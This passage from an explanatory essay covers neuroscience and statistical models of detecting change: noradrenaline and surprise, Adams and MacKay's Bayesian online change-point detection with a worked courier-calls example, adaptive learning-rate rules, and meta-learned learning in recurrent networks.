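| Mouse is about to ignore the starting signal | Weaker rise in background activity | Stronger rise in background activity |
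| Water arrives or fails to arrive | More often excited by water | More often excited by its absence |

Responses in the locus coeruleus tend to change gradually with a neuron's position. Position explained only about 15 to 17 percent of the variation in how strongly neurons responded to switching or to ignored signals, so the region does not divide neatly into two parts.

Neurons near the top supply the cortex, and their input to the frontal cortex rose with the reward prediction error, which is positive when a spout is better than expected and negative when it is worse. Unexpected uncertainty has no sign, because an unusually good outcome and an unusually bad one can both indicate a new regime. The cortex therefore seems, at least in this task, to receive a signal about how good an outcome was as well as any signal it receives about change.

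The greater activity during switches still supports the idea that noradrenaline helps the brain respond to a changed world. But a single variable called "NE" now looks too simple. Inferences from the pupil are also weaker, because its size combines the influence of neurons that may be responding to different events.

The most secure finding about learning is that larger arousal responses correlate with more learning when surprising changes tend to last and with less when they don't. The drug results make it plausible that noradrenaline contributes to this relationship, but the drugs' effects vary between people, and dopamine may account for part of them.

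### Pausing after a surprise

Whether surprise also slows behaviour is a separate question. Wessel and Aron studied it by stimulating the motor cortex with a magnetic pulse and measuring the resulting muscle twitch. According to *Unexpected sounds induce a rapid inhibition of eye-movement responses*, the twitch is smaller about 150 milliseconds after a novel sound, even in muscles not used for the task. The same reduction occurs when people successfully stop a movement, which suggests that surprise engages the brain's stopping system.

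That system probably includes the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps hold back movement. In *Surprise disrupts cognition via a fronto-basal ganglia suppressive mechanism*, Wessel, Jenkinson and colleagues (2016) tested whether the suppression extends to thought. They recorded from the nucleus in patients with Parkinson's disease and recorded EEG in healthy people. They argue that the suppression does extend to thought and can disrupt what a person is holding in memory.

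An event can be surprising without being new. *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* gives the example of finding a familiar shirt in the fridge. An unfamiliar animal at the zoo, by contrast, is new but not very surprising. The study concludes that unexpected sights and sounds engage a common mechanism for inhibiting action.

*Causal role for the subthalamic nucleus in interrupting behavior* (Fife, Gutierrez-Reed and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments on mice licking milk. In ten mice whose subthalamic neurons responded to light, a 50-millisecond flash after the second lick often ended the bout of licking or delayed the next lick. The flash had no such effect in eight control mice. In other mice, a surprising light and sound also cut bouts short. Inhibiting the subthalamic nucleus in 11 mice weakened this interruption, compared with seven controls,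 but inhibiting it without a surprise didn't change licking. So the subthalamic nucleus helps to interrupt licking after a surprise.

A surprise may disturb movement in both directions rather than only suppress it. *Involuntary motor responses are elicited both by rare sounds and rare pitch changes* found that unexpected sounds made the force people exerted alternately rise and fall. The first clear change was an increase, a little over 200 milliseconds after the sound. An earlier study had found a small decrease before that.

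In Filipowicz and colleagues' task, people also took longer to make their next prediction after a surprising tone. But for a typical participant, the correlation between the size of the pupil's response and the time taken was only 0.12. The delay may reflect the time needed to revise a belief, and any contribution from arousal is small.

### Switching and exploring

Research on noradrenaline has more often linked it to switching behaviour. Nassar notes that pupils widen when people try alternatives while unsure which option is best. He also suggests that the locus coeruleus might represent change-point probability in short bursts and relative uncertainty in its steady background activity. This builds on Aston-Jones and Cohen's theory that short bursts help an animal carry out its current task, while high background activity leads it to leave that task and explore.

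The animal evidence points in a similar direction. In mice, neurons that project to the cortex were more active when the animal changed its choice, and in rats, input from the locus coeruleus made choices more random. The neurons with high background activity before ignored signals are a partial exception, because those mice did nothing at all. But whether a mouse ignored the signal depended on its recent rewards, so it may have lost interest rather than become cautious, which would agree with Aston-Jones and Cohen's theory.

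The same event can both suppress movement and lead an animal to switch its behaviour. The suppression appears within a fifth of a second and the switch appears in a later choice, so an animal that briefly stops may then try something new. It is well established that unexpected events can interrupt movement and that the subthalamic nucleus is involved. Whether noradrenaline contributes to the interruption is still conjecture, because the experiments on pausing did not alter noradrenaline. The surprises in those experiments were also mostly isolated sounds and flashes, which are oddballs rather than changes of regime.

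A pause of this length is very different from acting cautiously. The mice could start licking again without penalty, and none of the tasks offered a choice between a reversible action and a harmful one. If noradrenaline pushes animals towards exploring, its release after a change could even make them more willing to take risks.

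## Bayesian online change-point detection

Yu and Dayan thought exact inference about changes required too much computation for a brain. Adams and MacKay made it practical for a computer by organising it around a single unknown, the run length, which is the time since the last change. Their algorithm works online, meaning it updates after every observation. They had in mind machines such as robots, whose surroundings may change when someone closes a door or moves the furniture.

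### Tracking the run length

The algorithm assumes that observations within a regime are independent draws from one distribution, and that each new regime has parameters unrelated to the old ones. For each possible run length r, it computes a weight equal to the joint probability of r and all the data so far. It also makes a separate forecast for each r, using only the last r observations. After fifty calls to the courier, for example, a run length of 3 is the hypothesis that only the last three calls belong to the current regime.

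When a new observation arrives, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. Let w(r) be the old weight of run length r, π(r) the probability that its forecast gave to the new observation, and H(r) the hazard rate at that run length. The algorithm then makes two updates:

growth: new w(r + 1) = w(r) × π(r) × (1 − H(r))

change point: new w(0) = sum over all r of w(r) × π(r) × H(r)

Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the run-length posterior, the probability of each run length given the data. A run length gains probability when its forecast fits the new observation better than the other forecasts do.

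The hazard rates for all run lengths make up the hazard function, which follows from an assumption about how long regimes last:

hazard rate at length g = P(regime lasts exactly g steps) / P(regime lasts at least g steps)

For a courier that changes its interface every Monday, the hazard function would be close to zero during the week and close to one at its end. The simplest choice is a constant hazard rate, written h below.

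To predict the next observation, the algorithm averages the forecasts of all run lengths, weighting each by its posterior probability. When probability moves to short run lengths, the prediction depends on fewer and more recent observations. The posterior therefore determines how fast the algorithm learns, so no separate learning rate is needed. Adams and MacKay tested the algorithm on measurements taken while drilling a well, where the average reading jumps as the drill enters a new layer of rock. The uncertainty of the predictions rose just after each jump, when the algorithm had little data from the new layer.

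The number of possible run lengths grows by one with each observation, and so does the work per step. Over 10,000 observations, this comes to about 50 million updates. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the least likely long runs once their combined probability falls below a threshold such as 0.0001. The average work per step then depends on the typical run length rather than the length of the whole record, although the worst case is no better. Another option is to keep a fixed number of the most likely run lengths. With fifty, the same 10,000 observations need at most half a million updates. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* replaces the full set with a few delta rules.

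### Why run length zero says nothing about the data

With a constant hazard rate h, the posterior probability of run length zero in Adams and MacKay's algorithm always equals h, so it can't be used to tell whether the regime has just changed. Both updates use the same products, w(r) × π(r). The growth update multiplies each product by 1 − h, and the change-point update multiplies each by h and sums the results, so run length zero receives a fraction h of the total whatever the observation was. Alami, Maillard and Féraud (2020) prove an equivalent result in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay*.

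This is because, in this version of the algorithm, run length zero means the old regime ended with the latest observation and the next one will be the first of a new regime. There are no data from the new regime yet, so there is no evidence for or against it. Evidence for a change appears in the total probability of short run lengths, such as one, two and three.

Other versions define run length zero differently. In *Non-stationary coin tosses* (2024), a tutorial, it means that the latest observation is the first of a new regime, so its probability changes with the data. The documentation of Fast-BOCPD, a software library, calls the probability of run length zero the change-point probability. Its written formula follows Adams and MacKay, which would keep that probability constant, but its code outline uses the tutorial's convention. The choice matters because an alarm set on this probability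 in the original version would either never go off or never stop.

### A worked example with failed calls

Suppose an agent has made 50 calls to a courier's database, of which 49 succeeded and one failed. The hazard rate is 0.01. The opening example of the courier took the failure rates before and after a change as known, but here the agent has to estimate both. It starts each regime with a Beta(1,1) prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The forecast for a run is then:

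probability that the next call fails = (failures in the run + 1) / (calls in the run + 2)

To keep the arithmetic short, we count the first 50 calls as one regime and leave out run length zero, which concerns only the next call.

Now another call fails. The probability of this was 2/52, or 0.038, under the old regime, and is 1/2 under a new regime with no data. The two weights are 0.99 × 0.038 = 0.038 and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the probability of a change is 0.005 / 0.043, or about 12 percent. If the next call fails too, the regime may have changed before the first failure or between the two, and the algorithm adds the probabilities of both cases. The table also shows the result for a less reliable courier, with 35 successes and 15 failures in the first 50 calls.

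| Further failures in a row | Probability of a recent change after 49 successes and 1 failure | Probability of a recent change after 35 successes and 15 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 62% | 5% |
| 3 | 94% | 11% |

A change becomes more likely than not after two failures by the reliable courier, but only after six by the unreliable one. The first failure multiplies the odds of a change by about 13 for the reliable courier and by only 1.6 for the unreliable one, because the unreliable courier's old regime had already produced many failures. Expected uncertainty therefore determines how much evidence is needed to infer a change, as it does in Yu and Dayan's threshold rule. Their rule requires nine mismatches for a cue that fails 30 percent of the time, mainly because it fixes the new regime's forecast at one half. In the courier example, that forecast rises to 2/3 after one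 failure and 3/4 after two.

After three failures, the predicted chance that the next call to the reliable courier will fail has risen from 4 to 75 percent. A plain average over all 53 calls, with the same prior, would put it at only 9 percent. For the unreliable courier, the algorithm's prediction rises from 31 to 39 percent. The algorithm can also reverse its inference, since the probability of a change falls from 12 to about 5 percent if the reliable courier's first failure is followed by a success.

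No cleverer detector could avoid this dependence on noise. Alami and colleagues give a lower limit on the average detection delay for any method that keeps its probability of a false alarm below δ. For small δ, it is roughly:

log(1/δ) / KL(new failure rate, old failure rate)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how strongly data from the new regime are evidence against the old one. With δ at 1 percent, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2 to 50 percent takes at least about 4 calls on average, and detecting a rise from 30 to 50 percent takes at least about 53. These figures are approximate because the limit holds exactly only as δ approaches zero.

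### Turning the posterior into an alarm

The algorithm maintains probabilities but, as Alami and colleagues put it, "performs no detection at all", so the user has to decide when the probabilities justify an alarm. Alami and colleagues add a rule that compares the run starting at the last alarm with runs starting at every later point. When a later run has more weight, the system declares a change, discards the older data and starts again. They also simplify how new runs receive their initial weight, which lets them prove limits on false alarms and detection delay.

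Another option is to wait for more data before reporting a change. Facebook's Kats library waits for a set number of further observations, ten by default, and reports a change only if its probability exceeds a threshold. According to the documentation, a spike could be mistaken for a change if the wait is shorter. Waiting for ten more observations may be acceptable when the data are server temperatures, but an agent could delete many folders if it makes ten more calls before a change is reported.

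### When the hazard rate is wrong

After one more failure by the reliable courier, the probability of a change is 1 percent with a hazard rate of 0.001, 12 percent with 0.01 and 59 percent with 0.1. A hazard rate that is far too high produces false alarms from single failures. A rate that is too low delays detection, but further evidence can still reveal the change. With a rate of 0.001, the reliable courier needs three failures in a row instead of two before a change is more likely than not, and the unreliable courier needs nine instead of six.

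Saatçi, Turner and Rasmussen (2010), in *Gaussian Process Change Point Models*, found that the algorithm's performance is highly sensitive to its settings, which include the hazard rate and the prior for a new regime. They learn these settings from data by adjusting them to raise the probability the algorithm gives to each observation before it arrives. Kats uses a simpler method, trying a handful of hazard rates between 0.001 and 0.02.

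Both approaches need a past record with enough change points. Saatçi and colleagues trained one model on a recording of a honeybee's dance with four changes. A newly deployed agent may have seen none, and a service that changes once a year provides little to learn from.

The algorithm can instead treat the hazard rate as another unknown and update it along with the run length. Mellor and Shapiro (2013), in *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection*, do this for a rate that stays constant. The model that Filipowicz and colleagues used to estimate their participants' beliefs lets the hazard rate change, with a fixed probability on each trial. That probability is still an assumption, though an error in it may do less harm than an error in an assumed hazard rate.

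### Outliers

Suppose the courier takes 2 seconds to answer on average, with a standard deviation of half a second, and one answer takes 12 seconds. That is 20 standard deviations above the mean. If the agent models response times with a normal distribution, the old regime gives this answer a probability close to zero. A new regime, whose mean could be almost anything, fits far better, so the algorithm infers a change at any reasonable hazard rate. When the next answer takes 2 seconds again, it infers a second change.

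This is an oddball, and the algorithm handles it badly because it can't return to an earlier regime. In Li and colleagues' explanation of the pupil response, an oddball is also followed by two switches, but the second leads back to the old context. The algorithm has to relearn the 2-second average from scratch.

Many other change-point methods share this weakness and add change points simply to fit outliers, as Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016) note in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*. The methods they adapt choose change points by minimising a total penalty for poor fit. They show that such a method can withstand arbitrarily extreme outliers only if the penalty for each observation has an upper limit. Without that limit, a single observation can always be extreme enough to make an extra change point worthwhile.

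*Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (2018) introduced the first Bayesian online method that resists outliers. The method limits the influence of observations that fit the model badly, but it needs slow approximations for every run length at every step. In *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023) down-weighted extreme observations in a way that keeps the updates exact and simple, and their method ran more than ten times faster than the 2018 one.

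They compared it with the standard algorithm on ten simulated series, each with 600 observations, six change points and 2 percent outliers. On average, 91 percent of the changes that the robust version reported were real, against 60 percent for the standard one. The robust version found 88 percent of the real changes, and the standard one found 83 percent. The average delay was 1.6 observations for the robust version and 1.1 for the standard one, a small difference given how much the delays varied.

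The standard and robust algorithms gave different results for the day in April 2013 when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index fell 150 points within seconds and then recovered. The standard algorithm found three change points, and the robust one found none. Both detected the change when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and prices stayed down.

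The well-drilling data contain outliers too. Altamirano and colleagues report that researchers, including Adams and MacKay, have usually removed them before running their algorithms. An agent in use can't clean its data in advance, so the robust results are the better guide to how such a method would perform. Even those slightly overstate its performance, because one setting of the robust version came from the complete data set, which an online system would not have. The results depended little on that setting, however.

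### Dependent data and gradual change

The algorithm also assumes that observations within a regime are independent, which is false for many series. River levels, for example, are correlated from one day to the next, so the algorithm may mistake an ordinary run of high values for a new regime. If a courier's time-outs cluster in ten-minute outages, it would probably treat each outage as a separate short regime.

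Saatçi and colleagues keep the run-length updates but replace the forecast inside each regime with one from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves that can represent how nearby observations resemble each other. One version predicts each observation from its time, and another from the few observations before it. In a third, the smoothness and noise level of the curve can also change at each change point.

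The benefit depended on the data. On yearly low-water levels of the Nile, adding change points to the second version improved its predictions by less than the margin of error. On the bee dance, the improvement was clear. On 35 years of daily snowfall at Whistler in Canada, the third version did much better than the others, since snowfall varies greatly during storms and not at all between them.

Saatçi and colleagues also analyzed the bee data with CUSUM, a classical detector that adds up deviations from the expected value and raises an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold. It either missed changes or raised many alarms after a single change, and it could not withdraw a mistaken alarm. With a run-length posterior, later observations can undo a mistaken alarm by shifting probability back to a longer run. But a simple implementation with Gaussian processes needs computing time that grows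 with the fifth power of the length of the series, so the method depends heavily on shortcuts and pruning.

Gradual change violates a different assumption, that there is a change point at all. If the courier's response time rises by a hundredth of a second a day, no single day begins a new regime. The standard algorithm can only approximate the slope with a series of short regimes, or lag behind it with a longer one. It is better to include the trend in the model of a regime. Kats offers a version in which each regime follows a straight line, so a steady rise counts as normal and only a change of slope counts as a change point. But the system may then never raise an alarm about a slow deterioration, however far it goes.

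### Many variables at once

An agent might monitor hundreds of variables, such as response times, error codes and the content of replies. The Bayesian method then needs a joint forecast of all of them for every run length. In Altamirano and colleagues' version, the computation per observation grows with the square of the number of variables. The forecast also needs a realistic model of how the variables are related, and errors in that model can look like changes.

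Papagiannouli, Sun and Spokoiny (2025), in *High-Dimensional Change Point Detection via Graph Spanning Ratios*, avoid specifying such a model. Graph-based methods link similar observations and check whether those before and after a possible change point form separate groups. The paper's method works with unknown distributions, controls the probability of errors, and detects changes well from short windows of recent data. However, the smallest change it can reliably detect grows with the number of variables. The method is also not Bayesian, so it gives no probabilities over run lengths from which to make predictions.

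*CHASM* (2026) addresses online detection of changes in how variables depend on each other and on their own past. A monitor that checked each variable separately could miss these changes. For example, a courier's "delivered" status might stop coinciding with a signature, even though the share of parcels marked delivered and the share signed for both stay the same.

### A probability without a rule for action

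In both the algorithm and Yu and Dayan's model, doubt about the current regime rises when observations fit it badly, and predictions rely more on recent evidence after a change. The model used in *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* makes the two more similar by reducing the calculation to a single change-point probability. The standard algorithm also shares a weakness with the pupil response, since an oddball can trigger both.

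The algorithm can revise an earlier inference because it keeps many hypotheses, whereas Yu and Dayan's learner keeps one. Noradrenaline may also help an animal to interrupt or switch its behaviour, but the algorithm outputs probabilities without a rule for acting on them.

Mellor and Shapiro had to add such a rule for a problem in which a system chooses repeatedly among several options whose chances of producing a reward can change abruptly. The system uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible reward rate for each option from its current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. After the system infers a change, its beliefs are vague, so the draws vary more and it tries more options. On records of news clicks and currency prices, this worked better than the other methods they tested.

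The added rule therefore makes the system explore after a change. That would suit an agent looking for a working address for the courier's database, where a wrong guess results in one failed call, but an agent about to cancel four hundred orders would need a different rule for responding to the same run-length posterior.

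## From change-point probability to an adjustable learning rate

Adams and MacKay's algorithm needs a separate forecast for every run length, while a delta rule stores a single estimate. In 2010 the neuroscientist Matthew Nassar and his colleagues published a delta rule that approximates the full calculation closely by changing its learning rate on every trial.

### One estimate instead of many

The reduced rule considers only whether the regime changed at the latest observation. If it did, earlier observations no longer matter and the estimate should move all the way to the new one, which means a learning rate of 1. If it did not, the learning rate should equal the relative uncertainty, τ, the share of the total uncertainty that comes from not knowing the current mean. For a learner that began with no knowledge and has seen nine observations from one regime, τ is 0.1. Weighting the two learning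 rates by their probabilities gives:

α = Ω × 1 + (1 − Ω) × τ = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ

Here α is the learning rate and Ω is the change-point probability. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* gives the formula for Ω when outcomes lie between 0 and 300:

Ω = U × H / (U × H + N × (1 − H))

H is the hazard rate. U is the probability density of the outcome if the regime has changed. The rule treats all outcomes as equally likely in that case, so U is 1/300. N is the density if the regime has not changed, taken from a normal distribution centred on the current estimate.

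Suppose the estimate is 100, the hazard rate is 0.1, the predictive standard deviation is 25 and τ is 0.1. If the next outcome is 120, N is 0.0116 and Ω is about 0.03. The learning rate is then 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.1, or about 0.13. Larger errors give very different results:

| Prediction error | Change-point probability (Ω) | Learning rate (α) | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 103 |
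| 50 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 112 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 165 |

An error of 80 is four times as large as an error of 20 but moves the estimate about 25 times as far. The effect of an error also depends on the learner's estimate of the outcome noise. With a predictive standard deviation of 10 instead of 25, an error of 50 would give a learning rate close to 1.

The rule must also update τ. Let σ² be the variance of the noise and δ the prediction error. The variance of the new estimate, V, and the new value of τ are:

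V = Ωσ² + (1 − Ω)τσ² + Ω(1 − Ω)(δ(1 − τ))²

new τ = V / (V + σ²)

The first term of V applies if the regime changed, when the learner has only one relevant observation, and the second applies if it did not. The third reflects the distance between the estimates of the mean in the two cases. In the example, after an outcome of 180, the best estimate would be 108 if the regime had not changed and 180 if it had. τ rises from 0.1 to about 0.7, so the next observation will also move the estimate a long way, even if it is unsurprising.

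The full algorithm would keep 108 and 180 as separate hypotheses and use later observations to decide between them. The reduced rule saves memory by merging them into a single estimate of 165, but it loses information, because only the higher τ shows that the two differed.

*Neural encoding of task-dependent errors during adaptive learning* (Kao, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used a version of this rule to explain how 16 people searched for a reward among ten targets in a circle. In an unstable condition, the best target moved with a hazard rate of 0.35 and always held the reward. In a noisy condition, the hazard rate was only 0.02, but the reward appeared at a nearby target 40 percent of the time. People usually switched targets after any error in the unstable condition. In the noisy condition, they often ignored small errors unless they had made other errors recently.

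The reduced rule reproduced both patterns. In the unstable condition, though, a fixed learning rate of about 0.96 explained people's choices better. That condition had no noise, so an error by someone who knew the best target could only mean that the target had moved, and adjusting the learning rate would help little.

### A mixture of delta rules

Robert Wilson, Nassar and Joshua Gold simplified the full algorithm in a different way in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*. Their model runs several delta rules, each with its own fixed learning rate, and takes a weighted average of their predictions. Each rule stands for one run length, with learning rates ranging from near 1 for a regime that has just begun to low values for one that has lasted a long time.

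As in the full algorithm, a rule gains weight when it predicts the latest observation well, and some weight moves to the fastest rule in case a change point has occurred. If no change occurs, the run length should grow by one, but the model may have no rule for the new length. For example, if it has rules for run lengths of 5 and 10 but none in between, it moves a fifth of the first rule's weight to the second at each step, so the run length still grows by one on average.

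The model loses some accuracy because it has fewer run lengths and because a delta rule only approximates an average over a fixed number of recent observations. Its weights fade gradually, so observations from before a change keep some influence. Wilson and colleagues compared the full algorithm with a mixture of 18 rules on three kinds of simulated data:

| What changes between regimes | Mean squared error, full algorithm | Mean squared error, mixture | Increase |
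|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a yes-or-no outcome | 0.037 | 0.041 | 11% |
| Mean | 13.9 | 16.4 | 18% |
| Standard deviation | 4.3 | 6.2 | 44% |

Far fewer rules may be enough for many purposes, since adding a second rule produced most of the improvement over a single fixed learning rate.

The mixture can also return to an earlier estimate more easily than the single adjustable rule can. Suppose one rule in the mixture has a learning rate of 0.1 and an estimate of 100. After an outcome of 180, its estimate rises only to 108. If the next outcome is 100 again, this rule predicts it far better than the rules with higher learning rates do, and most of the weight returns to it.

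When Wilson and colleagues fitted the models to the predictions of 30 people in Nassar's number task, a mixture of three rules did slightly better than the single adjustable rule. The three rules' fitted learning rates were 0.96, 0.82 and 0.52, so even the slowest rule relied mainly on the last few numbers. The best-fitting hazard rate was 0.45 for the adjustable rule, 0.12 for the mixture and 0.04 for the full algorithm. Because the fitted hazard rate depends so much on the model, it is weak evidence of how often people believe changes occur.

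### Surprise as a comparison of two beliefs

The formula for Ω contains a measure of surprise that applies to many kinds of data. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, define the surprise of an observation as:

S = probability of the observation under the prior / probability of the observation under the current belief

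The prior is what the learner would believe at the start of a new regime, before seeing any data from it. A value above 1 is evidence for a change, and a value below 1 is evidence against one. The learner then combines S with the hazard rate H:

γ = mS / (1 + mS), where m = H / (1 − H)

new belief = (1 − γ) × (old belief updated with the observation) + γ × (prior updated with the observation)

In the number example, an error of 20 gives a surprise of 0.29 and an error of 80 gives 35. With a hazard rate of 0.1, γ is 0.03 for the first error and 0.80 for the second, the same values as Ω. Liakoni and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian inference always takes this form when regimes change abruptly with a constant hazard rate and each new regime is unrelated to the last. Inference becomes approximate only when a learner simplifies the mixed belief, which otherwise becomes more complicated with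 every observation.

This measure differs from Shannon surprise, which depends only on how improbable an observation was. The courier's reply of half a record followed by gibberish is extremely improbable under the old regime, so its Shannon surprise is high. But if the reply would be just as improbable from a new interface, S is 1 and the reply is no evidence of a change. An improbable observation should speed up learning only if it is more probable under a new regime than under the old one.

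### Why the rule overreacts to an oddball

The comparison allows only for noise and a lasting change, so it does not account for oddballs, which are neither. In the number example, the rule treats every outcome from 0 to 300 as equally likely after a change, so an isolated outcome of 180 looks like a new regime, and the estimate jumps from 100 to 165. If the next outcome is 100, the learning rate is 0.73 by the formulas above, and the estimate falls to about 117. After another outcome of 100, the estimate is still about 109, so one oddball has made several predictions worse.

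Nassar and colleagues derived the corresponding rule for an environment with oddballs but no abrupt changes:

α = τ − Ωτ = (1 − Ω)τ

Ω is now the probability that the latest outcome was an oddball. Since an oddball carries no information about the next outcome, the learning rate after one should be 0, instead of the 1 that the change-point rule uses after a change point. With the same numbers as before, an error of 80 gives a learning rate of 0.02 and moves the estimate from 100 to about 102. Under both rules, the outcome is probably not ordinary noise, but the change-point rule moves the estimate about 40 times as far.

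They tested 39 people, who placed a shield on a circle to block cannonballs from a hidden cannon. In one condition the cannon occasionally took a new aim, and in the other its aim drifted slowly while an occasional ball landed at random. People learned more from surprising shots in the first condition and less in the second, in line with the two rules. However, participants knew in advance which condition they were in, as in Li and colleagues' colour experiment.

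A learner without that knowledge has to weigh three explanations for an error. Suppose changes and oddballs each have a probability of 0.05 per trial. After an error of 80, the probabilities are about 0.4 for a change, 0.4 for an oddball and 0.2 for noise. The learning rate that minimizes expected squared error is then about 0.42, which is too low after a real change and far too high after an oddball. No adjustment to the learning rate can solve this when the error occurs, but a learner that keeps the explanations separate can usually tell which is correct after one or two more observations.

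### Telling noise from volatility

So far the learner has known how noisy its observations are and how often the regime changes. It usually has to estimate both, and a large error can be evidence of either more noise or more volatility. The learner should learn more slowly if noise has increased, but faster if volatility has.

A rule based only on the size of the error cannot make this distinction. Ikwunne, Parham and Pulcu (2025), in *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, propose a rule in which the learning rate grows with the square of the error. They note that this scaling works poorly in stable but noisy environments, where large errors carry little information. Their rule therefore needs another setting that lowers the learning rate when noise is high, and the learner still has to estimate the noise level.

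Payam Piray and Nathaniel Daw address the problem in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*. They start from the Kalman filter, for a quantity that drifts a little at each step instead of jumping. Its learning rate is:

α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

Here w is the variance of the current estimate, v is the volatility (the variance of the drift at each step), and s is the stochasticity (the noise variance). Suppose w and v are both 1 and s is 8. The total variance is 10 and the learning rate is 0.2. Raising either v to 7 or s to 14 would increase the total to 16, so the next outcome would be equally hard to predict in both cases. But the learning rate would rise to 0.5 in the first case and fall to about 0.13 in the second.

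A learner can use the order of the outcomes to tell whether volatility or noise has increased. When the underlying quantity moves, later outcomes stay near its new value, so successive outcomes resemble each other. Noise affects each outcome separately, which makes successive outcomes less alike. Piray and Daw's model runs a Kalman filter for each of many combinations of volatility and noise, and gives more weight to the combinations that predict the outcomes well. This takes a series of observations, so the model can't tell with confidence whether a single large error came from volatility or noise.

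In simulations, Piray and Daw's complete model learned faster under high volatility and more slowly under high noise. When they removed its ability to estimate noise, it attributed all the extra variability to volatility and learned faster as noise increased. When they instead removed its ability to estimate volatility, it learned more slowly as volatility increased. A learner that tracks only one of the two will therefore adjust its learning rate in the wrong direction whenever the other changes.

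The model also accounts for two findings from animal experiments that seem to conflict. Rats that had learned to expect a moderate shock after a tone adapted faster to a stronger shock if the experimenters had left out a few shocks just beforehand. But animals that had received food after only some signals kept responding longer after the food stopped than animals that had received it after every signal. In the model, a sudden departure from a reliable pattern raises estimated volatility, while steady irregularity raises estimated noise.

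People do not always distinguish noise from volatility well. Pulcu and Browning had 70 people choose repeatedly between two shapes whose wins and losses varied, and changed the noise and volatility independently. Learning rates rose with volatility, as they should, but did not consistently fall with noise, and even rose with it when volatility was low. Bayesian learners that assumed a single average level of either noise or volatility for the whole task did not match this pattern. The learner that matched best had only a coarse estimate of each, in the extreme case just "high" or "low". This suggests that people do estimate noise but mistake some of it for volatility.

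McCoy and Lawson (2025), in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, found a related limit in two experiments with 80 and 160 people, who had to work out which of two cups more often hid a coin. More frequent reversals raised learning rates only when noise was low. *Environmental uncertainty shapes human effort learning* reports another exception to the expected pattern, in which volatility and noise both slowed people's learning about effort.

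The largest of these experiments had a clearer result. In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) asked 2,532 people to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. Participants knew from the instructions that the bird moved and that wind blew the bags off course, but they had to judge the strength of each effect themselves. On average, they learned faster when the bird moved more, and slower when the wind was stronger. Knowing that there were two separate causes may have helped them.

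Individuals varied widely around the average. Fang and Piray classed 526 people as responding correctly to both noise and volatility. Another 349 learned faster when noise increased, and 315 learned more slowly when volatility increased. Piray and Daw's damaged models made the same errors. More than half the participants fitted none of these three groups. Since each person completed only four blocks, some of the reversed patterns are probably due to chance.

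Piray and Daw suggested that anxious people underestimate noise and so treat random outcomes as signs of change. The evidence for this is mixed. In Fang and Piray's study, people whose learning sped up under noise scored higher on anxiety and depression than those whose learning slowed down under volatility. Across the whole sample, however, these scores were unrelated to how people adjusted to noise and were instead associated with faster learning in general. In McCoy and Lawson's first experiment, more anxious people were more likely to abandon a cup after a loss when noise was high, but their second, larger experiment found a different pattern.

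## Learning rates that networks acquire through training

Every learner described so far follows a rule that a researcher wrote. A neural network can instead acquire its own rule through meta-learning, in which it trains on many tasks and learns how to learn within each one. If conditions change often in some training tasks and rarely in others, the network can learn to adjust how fast it learns. It can still make these adjustments after engineers freeze its weights, the numerical strengths of its connections.

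### Two loops of learning

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) explains that meta-learning places one learning process inside another. The outer loop is ordinary training, in which an optimisation method gradually changes the network's weights to improve its average performance across many short tasks. The inner loop runs within a single task, where the weights stay fixed but the network's activity changes with each observation.

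The inner loop depends on memory. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so its response to an observation depends on earlier ones. One common design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), updates each of its memory cells as follows:

new memory = f × old memory + i × new content

Here f and i are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step from its latest input and its current activity. If the new content is the latest observation, then with f at 0.9 and i at 0.1 the formula is a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1. If several surprising observations then change the activity so that f falls to 0.1 and i rises to 0.9, the learning rate becomes 0.9. The weights, which determine how the gates respond, stay the same. A real network spreads its estimate over many cells and transforms the observations along the way, so usually no single gate gives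 the network's learning rate.

Binz and colleagues also explain why training should produce a sensible rule. If the outer loop favours networks that give a high probability to each next observation, the network with the best possible average performance across the training tasks makes the same predictions as exact Bayesian inference that uses those tasks as its prior. Training may not find this network, but in practice it often comes close. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks and Transformers, the design behind most language models, on sequences whose rules switch at hidden moments. Both learned to approximate the optimal algorithms. Such a network learns a hazard rate from how often changes occur in its training tasks, so nobody has to specify one.

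Other methods adjust an explicit learning rate. IDBD, which Richard Sutton published in 1992, tunes a separate rate for each input by gradient descent on the error. The rate rises when successive corrections to a weight go in the same direction and falls when they go in opposite directions. Networks with learned neuromodulation are trained to produce a signal that controls how strongly their connections change during use, which is closer to the role that many theories give noradrenaline. Both methods keep changing weights while the system runs, whereas a recurrent network with frozen weights holds what it has learned about a task only in its activity and loses it when that activity is reset.

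### A bandit with changing odds

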